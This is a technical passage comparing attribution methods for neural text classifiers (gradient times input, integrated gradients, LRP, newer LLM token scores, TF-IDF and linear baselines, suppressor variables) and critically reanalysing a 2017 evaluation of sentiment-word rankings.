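As in the example, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero reference, and LRP with a vanishing stabiliser give identical scores for any network made of linear layers, ReLUs and pooling, as long as it has no additive constants.

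Call the logit $F(x)$. If one multiplies the whole input by a positive number $\alpha$, every value in the network grows by the same factor, because sums, ReLUs, maxima and averages all scale in this way. Therefore

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $\alpha\nabla F(\alpha x) = \alpha\nabla F(x)$. The gradient is thus the same at every point between zero and the input, and its average along the path is simply its value at the input:

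$$\mathrm{IG}_j = x_j\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_j F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_j\cdot\nabla_j F(x).$$

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) give this proof in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Integrated gradients from zero add up to the logit, so gradient times input does too. Sarpong and Commey say this holds only for linear models, but it also holds for some nonlinear ones.

The argument for LRP, which follows Shrikumar and colleagues, works backwards from the output. The claim is that every unit's relevance equals its value times the gradient of the logit with respect to it, $R_k = a_k g_k$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the gradient is 1. Now suppose it is true of some layer, and let $s_k = \sum_i a_i w_{ik}$ be the sum that unit $k$ receives before its ReLU. If $s_k$ is positive, then $a_k = s_k$, and the unit passes down

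$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{s_k}\,a_k g_k = a_i w_{ik} g_k.$$

If $s_k$ is negative, the unit has no relevance to pass down, and its ReLU also blocks the gradient. Adding up the shares gives

$$R_i = a_i\sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{ik}g_k = a_i g_i,$$

where the last step is the chain rule. The claim therefore holds for the layer below as well. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights. At max pooling, the relevance and the gradient both go to the winning position, whose value equals the pooled value. Repeating the step down to the word vectors, and adding up each word's entries, gives gradient times input.

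Hesse and colleagues suggest leaving the constants out of a network so that a developer can get integrated gradients from a single gradient computation. They found that this lowered accuracy only slightly in two applications.

### How constants separate them

Most networks have constants, and each method handles them differently. The table shows the score of "great" in the example when the first filter adds a constant before its ReLU.

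| Constant | Filter value for "great" | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero | LRP with shared constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A constant of −2 acts as a threshold. "Great" now adds only 0.5 to the logit, but its gradient is unchanged, so gradient times input overstates its contribution threefold. With a constant of +2, the filter outputs 2 even for a vector of zeros. Integrated gradients exclude this amount because it is already present at the reference. LRP, as Arras and colleagues define it, assigns the amount to the word, and an all-zero vector in the same review would get a score of 1.

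Another version of LRP keeps the constant in the denominator but doesn't assign its share to any input, so part of the logit isn't attributed to any word. Ancona and colleagues show that this version equals gradient times input in any ReLU network, with or without constants.

The difference between the two versions affects a well-known objection to LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same word scores, and they give a pair for which LRP's scores differ:

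$$\begin{aligned} f &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big). \end{aligned}$$

For the inputs 3 and 1, both networks output 1. If LRP shares the constants and the stabiliser goes to zero, the scores are 2.5 and −1.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$, because the constant is in a different layer. Integrated gradients from zero give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP without shared constants gives 3 and −1 for both, so the objection doesn't apply to that version in ReLU networks, but its scores add up to 2, twice the output.

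With activation functions other than the ReLU, LRP differs from gradients even without constants. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP uses the ratio $f(s)/s$ where the gradient uses the activation function's slope $f'(s)$. The two are equal for the ReLU. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes very large when $s$ is near zero, and in their tests a few features received nearly all the relevance.

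A larger stabiliser also changes the scores and can sometimes improve them. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes gradient times input as noisy in deep networks and reports that LRP with a stabiliser works better in practice. If the stabiliser's share of the relevance is not assigned to any input, an active unit with value $s$ passes on only $s/(s+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance, so weakly active units pass on a smaller share.

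### Settings that change a ranking

Two people who use the same method on the same network can get different lists, because each method has settings that reports often leave out.

**From a vector to a number.** Bastings and colleagues list three ways researchers have reduced a word's gradient to one saliency score: the L2 norm, or ordinary length; the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values; and the mean of the entries. In the example, the L1 norm widens the lead of "cast" over "great", to 0.75 against 0.5. The mean's ranking looks best, with 0.25 for "great", 0.125 for "cast", 0 for "plot" and −0.125 for "dull", but only by luck, because the mean, like deconvolution saliency, depends on arbitrary signs. Reversing the sign of the first number in every word vector and filter puts "plot" first and "cast" last. In Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words on BERT, both norms did far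 better than the mean.

**Logit or probability.** The gradient of a class probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j} = p_c\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial (z_c - z_k)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient of the probability depends only on differences between logits, so a shared shift in the softmax weights can't change it. With two classes, it equals $p_c(1-p_c)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so it can't change their order. It varies between texts, from 0.25 when the two classes are equally probable to about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so averaging these scores over many reviews gives most weight to the reviews with uncertain predictions. For integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path and can reorder the words of a single text. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that, among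 gradient methods, the choice between probability and logit made a large difference only for integrated gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer logits because probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the total score that several strong words can receive. With their method, if one input of 100 pushes a sigmoid from 0.5 to nearly 1, it gets a score of 0.5. With a second input of 100, each gets 0.25, although neither has become weaker. They recommend subtracting the average weight over all classes before using the logits, which also removes the shift shared by all classes.

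The scores from integrated gradients depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0).

In a network with one-word filters and average pooling, using the same reference vector for every word shifts every score by the same amount. If "cast" is the reference in the example, the scores become 1.25, 0, −0.75 and −0.25. The order stays the same, but "plot" now counts against the positive class. In networks that mix words, the order can change too.

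Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the reference for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But the meaning of zero depends on the preprocessing. Arras and colleagues, for example, subtracted the mean of the training data from their word vectors, so a zero in their network stands for an average value. Other common references are the vectors for padding, for unknown words and for BERT's mask, a symbol standing in for a hidden word. In tests on BERT by Bastings and colleagues, the mask usually worked better than zeros.

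Transformers split rare words into pieces, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". Scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP are meant to be added up, so the natural way to score the whole word is to sum its pieces. Saliencies have no such natural rule, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the three pieces have saliencies of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and "dull", which is a single piece, has 0.7. Summing puts "unwatchable" first with 1.2, while taking the maximum or the mean puts "dull" first. Joining the three gradients into one vector and taking its length gives "unwatchable" 0.73, narrowly ahead of "dull". Summing saliencies favours words with many pieces, which are mostly rare words.

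### What changes in a transformer

The proof that the three methods coincide doesn't carry over to transformers. Attention multiplies the attention weights by the transformed vectors, and both depend on the text. For a product $x_1x_2$, gradient times input assigns the full product to each factor, so the scores add up to twice the output. Hesse and colleagues showed that if multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, integrated gradients from zero equal gradient times input divided by $k$. This covers a product of two factors on its own, where $k=2$. But a transformer combines products with sums and other operations, so no single $k$ fits the whole network.

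LRP's proportional rule is for sums, so LRP needs another rule for attention, which multiplies weights by vectors. One option is to treat the attention weights as fixed and pass all the relevance through the vectors. This preserves the total relevance but gives a word no credit for directing attention towards another word. Another option is to give half the relevance to the weights and half to the vectors. This credits such words, but the equal split is arbitrary.

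Normalisation causes a less obvious problem. BERT adds a vector for a word's position to the word's own vector, then rescales the result to a standard size. Lengthening the combined vector has almost no effect on the output, so its dot product with the gradient is close to zero for every word, however important. Scoring only the word's own vector reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Integrated gradients from zero don't necessarily help. If the path shrinks the whole combined vector, the output stays nearly constant until the vector is almost zero, and a sum over evenly spaced points can miss the change. This may be why integrated gradients from zero did exactly as well as gradient times input in all nine of the BERT tests by Bastings and colleagues, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output would reveal such a failure.

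### Newer scores for large language models

A large language model used as a classifier outputs the label as its next token (a word or piece of a word). Methods that explain next-token predictions can therefore also explain classifications, although researchers have mostly tested them on other tasks.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the vector $y$ that the model computes just before its last linear layer. The Jacobian $\partial y/\partial x_t$ contains the rate of change of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of token $t$'s vector. They choose a direction $v$ and score each token by

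$$\left\|v^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right\|.$$

A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. The choice of $v$ determines what the scores explain:

- In Semantic Scope, $v$ is the last layer's weights for one output token. The score is then the saliency of that token's logit.
- In Fisher Scope, $v$ is the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the probabilities of all output tokens together.
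- In Temperature Scope, $v$ is the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ makes the model more confident without changing the order of its predictions.

In a two-class classifier, the Fisher direction is the difference between the two classes' weights, so Fisher Scope ranks words by the saliency of the logit difference. It is a new score only when there are more than two possible outputs.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six open models with one to four billion parameters, using next-word prediction and translation from German. They replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. The best Scope beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input in 10 of 12 settings. The margins were small, the largest being 1.55 against 1.39 in a setting where random tokens scored 0.29. The comparison also slightly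 favours the new methods, because it takes the best of three new ones but the best of only two old ones. Semantic Scope, which is ordinary saliency, beat gradient times input in six settings and lost in the other six. Saliency therefore competes better in these models than the small convolutional example would suggest.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Their score for token $i$ is

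$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the predicted position, counted through all layers. $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives for the token, and $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the predicted probabilities. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. None of the terms can be negative, so the score doesn't distinguish words that support a class from words that count against it.

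The paper uses second derivatives because a gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the input would matter. But on a plateau the second derivative is usually close to zero as well. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, it is exactly zero. In the paper's example, a smooth version of the ReLU far below zero, it is about as small as the gradient. The masking term is more likely to detect the effect of a word whose input lies on a plateau.

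Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods, including integrated gradients and attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers. They left out gradient times input, and neither they nor Liu and colleagues included LRP. HETA's reported lead is very large. On a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, it scored 10.3 and the runner-up scored 2.05. However, some of the results are inconsistent. One measure can't exceed 1 by definition, yet the paper reports values up to 5.10. These results are weak grounds for choosing a method that takes much more time and memory than computing a gradient.

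## The simple baselines: TF-IDF and linear weights

Counting words takes far less computation than any of these methods, so a neural network's ranking is useful only if it is better than one based on counts. Yuan and colleagues compared their score vectors with two count-based baselines. TF-IDF needs only word counts, and TF-IDF-softmax trains a linear classifier on them.

### TF-IDF

TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is larger for words that few texts contain. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, define the value of word $t$ in text $k$ as

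$$x_{kt} = \mathrm{tf}_{kt}\cdot\log\frac{N}{N_t},$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{kt}$ is the word's frequency in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every text gets zero, which keeps words like "the" off the list. Horn and colleagues use a normalised count for the frequency, while Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, start from the plain count. Within a single text, the order of the words is the same either way.

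Suppose the review "great cast dull plot" comes from a collection of 1,000 reviews. "Great" appears in 200 of them, "cast" in 100, "dull" in 20 and "plot" in 250. With plain counts and natural logarithms, their TF-IDF values are 1.61, 2.30, 3.91 and 1.39. "Dull" ranks first because it is the rarest word, and would rank first whether the review was positive or negative. A misspelling that appeared in no other review would have a value of 6.91 and rank above all four.

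The TF-IDF calculation uses neither labels nor a classifier, so it can faithfully explain a classifier only by coincidence. It would give the same list if the task were to sort the reviews by genre, or if someone retrained the network to make the opposite predictions.

Yuan and colleagues used the labels by computing TF-IDF separately on the positive and the negative texts. This doesn't necessarily help, because a word can score lower in the class it is typical of, where it is less rare. Suppose half of the 1,000 reviews are positive, and "great" appears in 160 positive and 40 negative ones. If $N$ and $N_t$ count only the texts of one class, "great" has a value of $\ln(500/160) = 1.14$ in a positive review and $\ln(500/40) = 2.53$ in a negative one.

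Adding up each word's TF-IDF values over all the texts in a class gives a ranked list for that class. Horn and colleagues tried this on paragraphs from scientific papers about ten types of cancer. The word "patients" ranked high for lung cancer, although it does little to distinguish one cancer from another.

Such words do well because their average TF-IDF value can be high in every class. If a word appears once in a share $p$ of the texts in every class, its average value over the texts of a class is $p\ln(1/p)$. This reaches its maximum of 0.37 when $p$ is $1/e$, or about 37%. With ten classes of equal size, a word that appears once in 5% of the lung cancer texts and in no others averages only $0.05 \times \ln 200$, or 0.26, in that class. An uninformative word in about a third of all texts can therefore rank above a very informative one, and it will do so on every class's list.

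### TF-IDF-softmax

The other baseline trains a softmax classifier directly on the TF-IDF values. Each class $c$ has a weight $u_{ct}$ for each word and possibly a constant $b_c$, and the logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_t u_{ct}\,x_t.$$

A word's score is its term in this sum, $u_{ct}x_t$. The table shows these scores for the example review, using one possible set of weights for the positive class, next to the score vector of the small convolutional network.

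| Word | TF-IDF | Weight | Weight times TF-IDF | Convolutional score vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.61 | 1.5 | 2.41 | 6 |
| cast | 2.30 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| plot | 1.39 | −0.1 | −0.14 | 0 |
| dull | 3.91 | −0.5 | −1.96 | −2 |

The two classifiers rank the words in the same order. "Dull" is now last because its high TF-IDF value multiplies a negative weight. With no constant terms and weights of zero for the negative class, the four scores add up to a logit of 0.78 for the positive class, which gives a probability of 0.69.

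Gradient methods mostly agree in a linear classifier. The gradient of the logit is the weight, and gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and LRP without a constant all equal weight times value. If TF-IDF uses plain counts, deleting "great" or setting its value to zero lowers the logit by exactly 2.41. One ambiguity remains, because adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes the scores but not the predictions.

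A linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every context, so "great" adds 2.41 to the logit in both "great cast" and "not great". Yuan and colleagues' network has the same limitation, because a one-word filter gives a word the same value wherever it appears. Any advantage of their score vectors over this baseline therefore can't come from context, and most likely comes from the word vectors.

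Word vectors matter most for words that are rare or absent in the training texts. Zhang and colleagues limited their linear classifier to the 50,000 most frequent words in the training data, so it ignored all others. Yuan and colleagues, like Kim, started from ready-made word vectors. Even if "plodding" never appears in training, their network will score it similarly to "dull" if the two words have similar vectors. This similarity can also mislead the network, as with "good" and "bad".

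Adding phrases to the linear classifier lets it use some context. Zhang and colleagues also tried the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words, so "not great" could have its own weight. On Yelp reviews labeled positive or negative, this lowered the error rate from 6.3% to 4.6%, about the same as their best word-based convolutional network. For predicting the number of stars, adding phrases raised the error rate from 40.1% to 45.2%. Phrases also make the word scores less clear, because "great" now contributes through its own weight and through the weight of every phrase that contains it.

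### Weight or weight times value

Some methods rank words by their weights alone. Horn and colleagues advise against this for describing a class, because a classifier can give a large weight to a word that clearly identifies the class but appears in very few of its texts. Instead, for each word, they multiply the weight by the word's TF-IDF value in each text of the class and add up the products.

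Suppose "luminous" has a weight of 4 and appears once in each of three positive reviews and nowhere else. By weight, it ranks above "great", which has a weight of 1.5. Summing weight times TF-IDF over the positive reviews reverses the order, because "great" appears in 160 of them and totals 386, while "luminous" totals about 70. Within a single text, multiplying by TF-IDF instead favours rare words. In a review that contains both words, "luminous" scores 23 and "great" scores 2.41.

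Weights also depend on the units of the features. A classifier that uses plain counts makes the same predictions as the one in the table if its weights are 2.41, 0.46, −0.14 and −1.96. In the table, the weight of "great" is three times the size of the weight of "dull", but with plain counts it is only slightly larger. The products of weight and value are the same for both classifiers.

Horn and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also gives each class a weighted sum of the features but trains the weights differently. They trained one SVM to recognise the type of cancer (95% accuracy) and another to recognise the type of paragraph, such as abstract or methods (89.8%). For a methods paragraph from a lung cancer paper, the two SVMs highlighted different words, as they should, while TF-IDF gives the same values for both tasks. The SVM scores also showed evidence against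 a class, such as the phrase "breast cancer" as evidence against lung cancer. But "patients" still ranked fairly high, because its large TF-IDF values offset its low weight.

They add that these scores are meaningless unless the classifier is fairly accurate. This is good advice for describing a collection of texts. But the scores explain a bad classifier just as exactly as a good one, and the developer of a bad one may need them more.

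### Word statistics that use the labels

Even without a classifier, counts can also show which words are typical of a class, as long as the counts are compared between classes. Suppose the four words are distributed over 500 positive and 500 negative reviews as follows.

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Chi-squared | Log-odds divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 160 | 40 | 90 | 8.3 |
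| cast | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 120 | 130 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| dull | 2 | 18 | 13.1 | −3.0 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the word were unrelated to the class. For "great", the expected counts in each class are 100 reviews that contain the word and 400 that lack it. The statistic squares each difference from the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the four results. It has no sign, so one has to check the counts to see which class a word is associated with.

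Log-odds divide the odds that a positive review contains the word by the odds that a negative review does, and take the logarithm. The sign shows which class the word favors. Log-odds are unreliable for rare words, since a word that appears in only one review, a positive one, has infinite log-odds. A prior solves this by adding imaginary texts in which the word is equally common in both classes. The table assumes 100 such texts per class. Dividing by the standard error then lowers the scores of words with little data. After both steps, the word from a single review scores 0.7, far below "great".

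These log-odds put the four words in the same order as both classifiers did. They are a stronger baseline than plain TF-IDF for building a dictionary of words typical of a class, but Yuan and colleagues didn't compare against a statistic of this kind. Beating TF-IDF shows that a network has learned something from the labels, but simple counts could have done that too.

Horn and colleagues propose a similar statistic. They compare the share of texts in a class that contain the word with a threshold, which is the mean plus the standard deviation of the word's shares in the other classes. The score is the average of the difference between the share and the threshold and their ratio, with the ratio rescaled to be 0 when the two are equal and 1 when the share is at least four times the threshold. In the example, "great" has a share of 0.32 against a threshold of 0.08, so its score for the positive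 class is the average of 0.24 and 1, or 0.62. "Dull" is rare, but its high ratio raises its score for the negative class to 0.52.

They preferred this statistic for exploring unfamiliar texts, partly because it works for groups too small to train a classifier on. Their evidence was a set of word clouds that they judged by eye. One compared *New York Times* articles from the week of Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 with articles from the three weeks before. They warned that "Tuesday" could stand out because one period contains more Tuesdays. Statistics that use labels will pick up anything that differs between the classes, even if it would not differ in another collection.

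### Suppressor variables

Linear weights can mislead in a way that these statistics don't. Suppose that film reviewers use the word "like" in two ways. As praise ("I like it"), it appears only in positive reviews. In the phrase "looks like", it is equally common in both classes. Suppose also that "looks" appears only in this phrase. If a review contains $s$ uses of "like" as praise and $d$ uses of "looks like", the counts of the two words are

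$$x_1 = s + d \ \text{ for "like"}, \qquad x_2 = d \ \text{ for "looks"}.$$

The classifier needs $s$, and it can recover it exactly by subtracting one count from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The best weights are therefore 1 for "like" and −1 for "looks". Judging by the weights, "looks" is as strong a sign of a negative review as "like" is of a positive one. But "looks" is equally common in both classes, so chi-squared and log-odds would both score it at zero.

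A feature like "looks" is called a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the label but helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may affect blood pressure but be equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a model can use age to correct the reading, and age then gets a nonzero weight.

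Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues raised the problem for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a function originates, but a large weight might only mark a place where the model measures noise.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which both features contain noise and only the first contains the signal. If the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best weights satisfy

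$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The suppressor's weight can thus be larger than the informative feature's. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, it is about twice as large. Keeping only the top-k words would not remove such a feature, and with $k = 1$ it would be the only word left.

Gradient methods and LRP have the same problem, because in a linear model they all compute their scores from the weights. For example, a review with two uses of "like" and one of "looks" has a logit of 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so saliency ranks the two words equally. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and LRP all give "like" a score of 2 and "looks" a score of −1.

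LIME and SHAP have the same problem. LIME recovers roughly the same weights. The common version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the word's count and its average count, so "looks" gets a score of zero only when its count equals the average.

Non-linear models can have suppressors too. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a task in which the label depends on whether two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. The derivative of this product with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so the gradient gives the suppressor $x_3$ a nonzero score almost everywhere.

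In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on small artificial images. The signal was in the two left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class was in the two upper corners. Even when the linear classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, their weights, LRP and LIME all highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. The researchers designed the images to contain strong suppressors and say the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate. Estimating it for words is even harder, because these tests used images.

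### A correction and its cost

The remedy from 2014 scores each feature by its covariance with the classifier's output over the training data:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

In the film example, the output is $s$. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, the output's covariance with "like" is the variance of $s$, and its covariance with "looks" is zero. In the image tests, this method ignored the corner without class information. Brain researchers still use the correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, which applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions.

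However, covariance also gives nonzero scores to words the classifier doesn't use. If "plodding" has a weight of zero but tends to appear in the same reviews as "dull", it will vary with the output and get a negative score. The corrected list is useful for a dictionary, but it no longer shows which of the two words affects the classifier's output.

Gjølbye and colleagues adapt the correction to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as the one LIME produces. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training examples. They use this output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model. In the three-feature example, the suppressor's score drops to zero.

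The method also did better than its competitors on artificial images, but the researchers chose each method's settings using images with known correct explanations, which aren't available for an ordinary collection of reviews. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples close to the one it explains, and these may be hard to find for long texts with thousands of possible words.

### Whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake

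Haufe and colleagues think it usually is. They argue that people who see a high score assume the feature is related to the target, so a method should give a score only to features statistically associated with it. They describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be using the attribute to remove irrelevant differences from another feature, and the score alone doesn't show which. For the same reason, someone compiling a dictionary of negative words would be wrong to include "looks".

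One can reply that a classifier that subtracts the count of "looks" does use the word. Without it, the classifier would mistake "looks like" for praise, so an explanation that left it out would not be faithful. In their image study, Wilming and colleagues distinguish the features that influence a model from those related to the label. They accept that finding influential features can help with debugging, but object that correlated features don't vary independently in real data, so changing one of them alone reveals little about the model's normal behaviour. Haufe and colleagues go further and question what it means to "use" a feature in such cases. In the film example, the output is always $s$, which is independent of how often "looks" appears.

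This objection is weaker for text, because writers can break the pattern at any time. "It looks gorgeous and I like it" contains each word once, so the classifier gives it a logit of zero and fails to detect the praise. A developer could anticipate this error from the score of −1 for "looks", but not from the corrected score of zero. Haufe and colleagues themselves note that a developer may want to find every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. A score for "looks" is therefore a mistake in a list of words that indicate negative reviews, but not in a list of words that affect the classifier's output.

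## The 2017 comparison of score vectors, saliency and baselines

Yuan and colleagues ran three experiments comparing their score vectors with TF-IDF, TF-IDF-softmax and saliency as ways to list words that indicate a class. For film reviews, they checked the results against a published list of sentiment words. For tweets about sexism and racism, they used words that two experts had marked as relevant. They had no reference words for fake hotel reviews. They concluded that score vectors did best in all three experiments, but their results support a narrower claim.

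The method scores the words in each text for the text's correct class. The networks misclassified about a fifth of the film reviews, so the scores for those reviews are for a class that the network did not predict. This is reasonable for finding words that indicate a class, but it can't explain a network's mistakes.

### Sentiment words in film reviews

The film reviews came from two collections, MR (Movie Review) and SST, whose texts average 20 and 19 words respectively. Kim describes SST as an extension of MR, so similar results on the two do not independently confirm each other.

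The researchers split each collection into ten parts, trained on nine, ranked the words in the tenth, and repeated this for every part (ten-fold cross-validation). TF-IDF needs no training, so they computed it once. The answer key had 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words. The table gives the percentage of each method's top-k words that are in the key.

| Method | MR top-1 | MR top-3 | MR top-5 | SST top-1 | SST top-3 | SST top-5 |
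|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score vector, average pooling | 66.80 | 43.28 | 30.43 | 71.24 | 45.32 | 31.25 |
| Score vector, max pooling | 61.01 | 40.04 | 29.12 | 68.35 | 42.90 | 30.50 |
| TF-IDF-softmax | 43.93 | 34.10 | 28.39 | 50.67 | 37.51 | 31.03 |
| Saliency, max pooling | 29.55 | 25.28 | 21.38 | 35.67 | 29.51 | 23.83 |
| TF-IDF | 22.78 | 23.19 | 22.87 | 25.14 | 25.08 | 23.55 |
| Saliency, average pooling | 17.52 | 12.71 | 11.22 | 17.83 | 14.81 | 11.78 |

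For the single top word, the average-pooled score vector leads TF-IDF-softmax by 23 percentage points on MR and 21 on SST. With five words, the lead shrinks to 2 points on MR and 0.2 on SST.

### How many words there were to find

The lead shrinks because most reviews contain very few words from the answer key. Yuan and colleagues also report precision and recall, and together these show how many. Suppose a method lists $k$ words per text, of which $h$ are in the key on average, and the average text contains $a$ words from the key. Then

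$$\text{precision} = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h}{a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = k\cdot\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

On MR, the average-pooled score vector has a top-5 precision of 30.32% and a recall of 76.53%, which gives $a = 1.98$. The top-1 and top-3 figures give the same value. With about two words to find, even a perfect method would have a top-5 precision of about 40%. TF-IDF-softmax has a top-5 recall of 75.10%, so both methods rank about three quarters of the key's words in their top five, and the score vector is better mainly because it ranks one of them first more often.

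On SST, the score vector has higher top-5 precision (31.38% against 30.81%) but lower recall (80.78% against 82.79%). This would be impossible if both methods ranked the same texts and were scored against the same key, because the method with more hits would lead on both measures. The figures imply 1.94 key words per text for the score vector and 1.86 for the other method, so something about the scoring differed slightly. Differences of a point or less are therefore too small to interpret.

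Top-1 precision has a ceiling too, since some reviews contain no word from the key. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many. If the key's words were scattered at random, with an average of two per review, about 14% of reviews would have none, and a perfect method would score about 86%.

The TF-IDF row doesn't fit this pattern. Its precision and recall on MR imply about six key words per text, three times as many as the other rows imply, so its recall can't be compared directly with theirs. But judged by recall alone, TF-IDF did no better than chance. It found 5.12% of the key words with one pick, 15.05% with three and 24.00% with five. Picking words at random from a 20-word text would find 5%, 15% and 25%, however many key words the text had.

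### Figures that disagree

Top-k accuracy and top-k precision are the same quantity by their definitions. For most methods, the reported values are within a couple of points of each other, a difference that separate training runs might explain. For max-pooled saliency, though, top-1 accuracy is 29.55% and top-1 precision is 16.75% on MR, and the corresponding figures on SST are 35.67% and 20.00%. The SST precision also conflicts with the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall and implies a precision of about 18%.

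The words that each method selected offer a hint about which figures are right. Yuan and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in a method's top-5 lists. These are the five most frequent words for each class:

| Method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Score vector, average pooling | best, live, great, entertaining, good | bad, too, not, dull, no |
| Score vector, max pooling | good, funny, best, well, love | too, not, no, bad, only |
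| TF-IDF-softmax | film, best, love, performances, good | movie, bad, just, like, feels |
| Saliency, max pooling | not, best, heart, performances, funny | bad, too, no, not, seems |
| TF-IDF | zone, good, ya, year, liked | bad, movie, hate, time, year |

The lower of the two top-5 precision figures for max-pooled saliency, 11.32%, is close to the 10% that random picks would achieve. Random picks would produce lists of the most common words in the collection, and words like "best", "heart" and "funny" don't seem to be among those, so the higher figures seem more believable.

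The choice affects the paper's conclusion that saliency is slightly better than TF-IDF. By top-k accuracy, max-pooled saliency outperforms TF-IDF in five of six comparisons, while average-pooled saliency does worse in all six. By precision, both versions do worse than TF-IDF in every comparison.

The reported size of the answer key, 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words, seems inconsistent with Yuan and colleagues' description of it. They say they combined Hu and Liu's sentiment lexicon with the strongly subjective words of the MPQA lexicon, but R Documentation's *data_dictionary_HuLiu* gives exactly that size for Hu and Liu's list alone. Course slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University give the same size for Hu and Liu's list, and list 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words for all of MPQA. Adding part of such a large list should have made the key longer, so the researchers probably used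 only Hu and Liu's list or reported the wrong size.

The difference matters for words on which the lists conflict. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) compares several sentiment lexicons and finds that "funny" is positive in MPQA but negative in Hu and Liu's list. "Funny" is among the ten most frequent words for positive reviews with TF-IDF-softmax, max-pooled saliency and max-pooled score vectors, but not with average-pooled score vectors, the winning method. Yuan and colleagues don't state whether a word must match the review's class to count as correct. If it must, scoring with Hu and Liu's list would have penalised three of the losing methods for a reasonable choice. One word can't explain a lead of 20 points, but it could explain part of the smaller gap between the two kinds of pooling.

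The top word in the TF-IDF-softmax lists is "film" for positive reviews and "movie" for negative ones. If the linear classifier used this difference in vocabulary, the lists are faithful to the classifier, even though both words count as errors under the answer key.

### Tweets and the leaked hashtag

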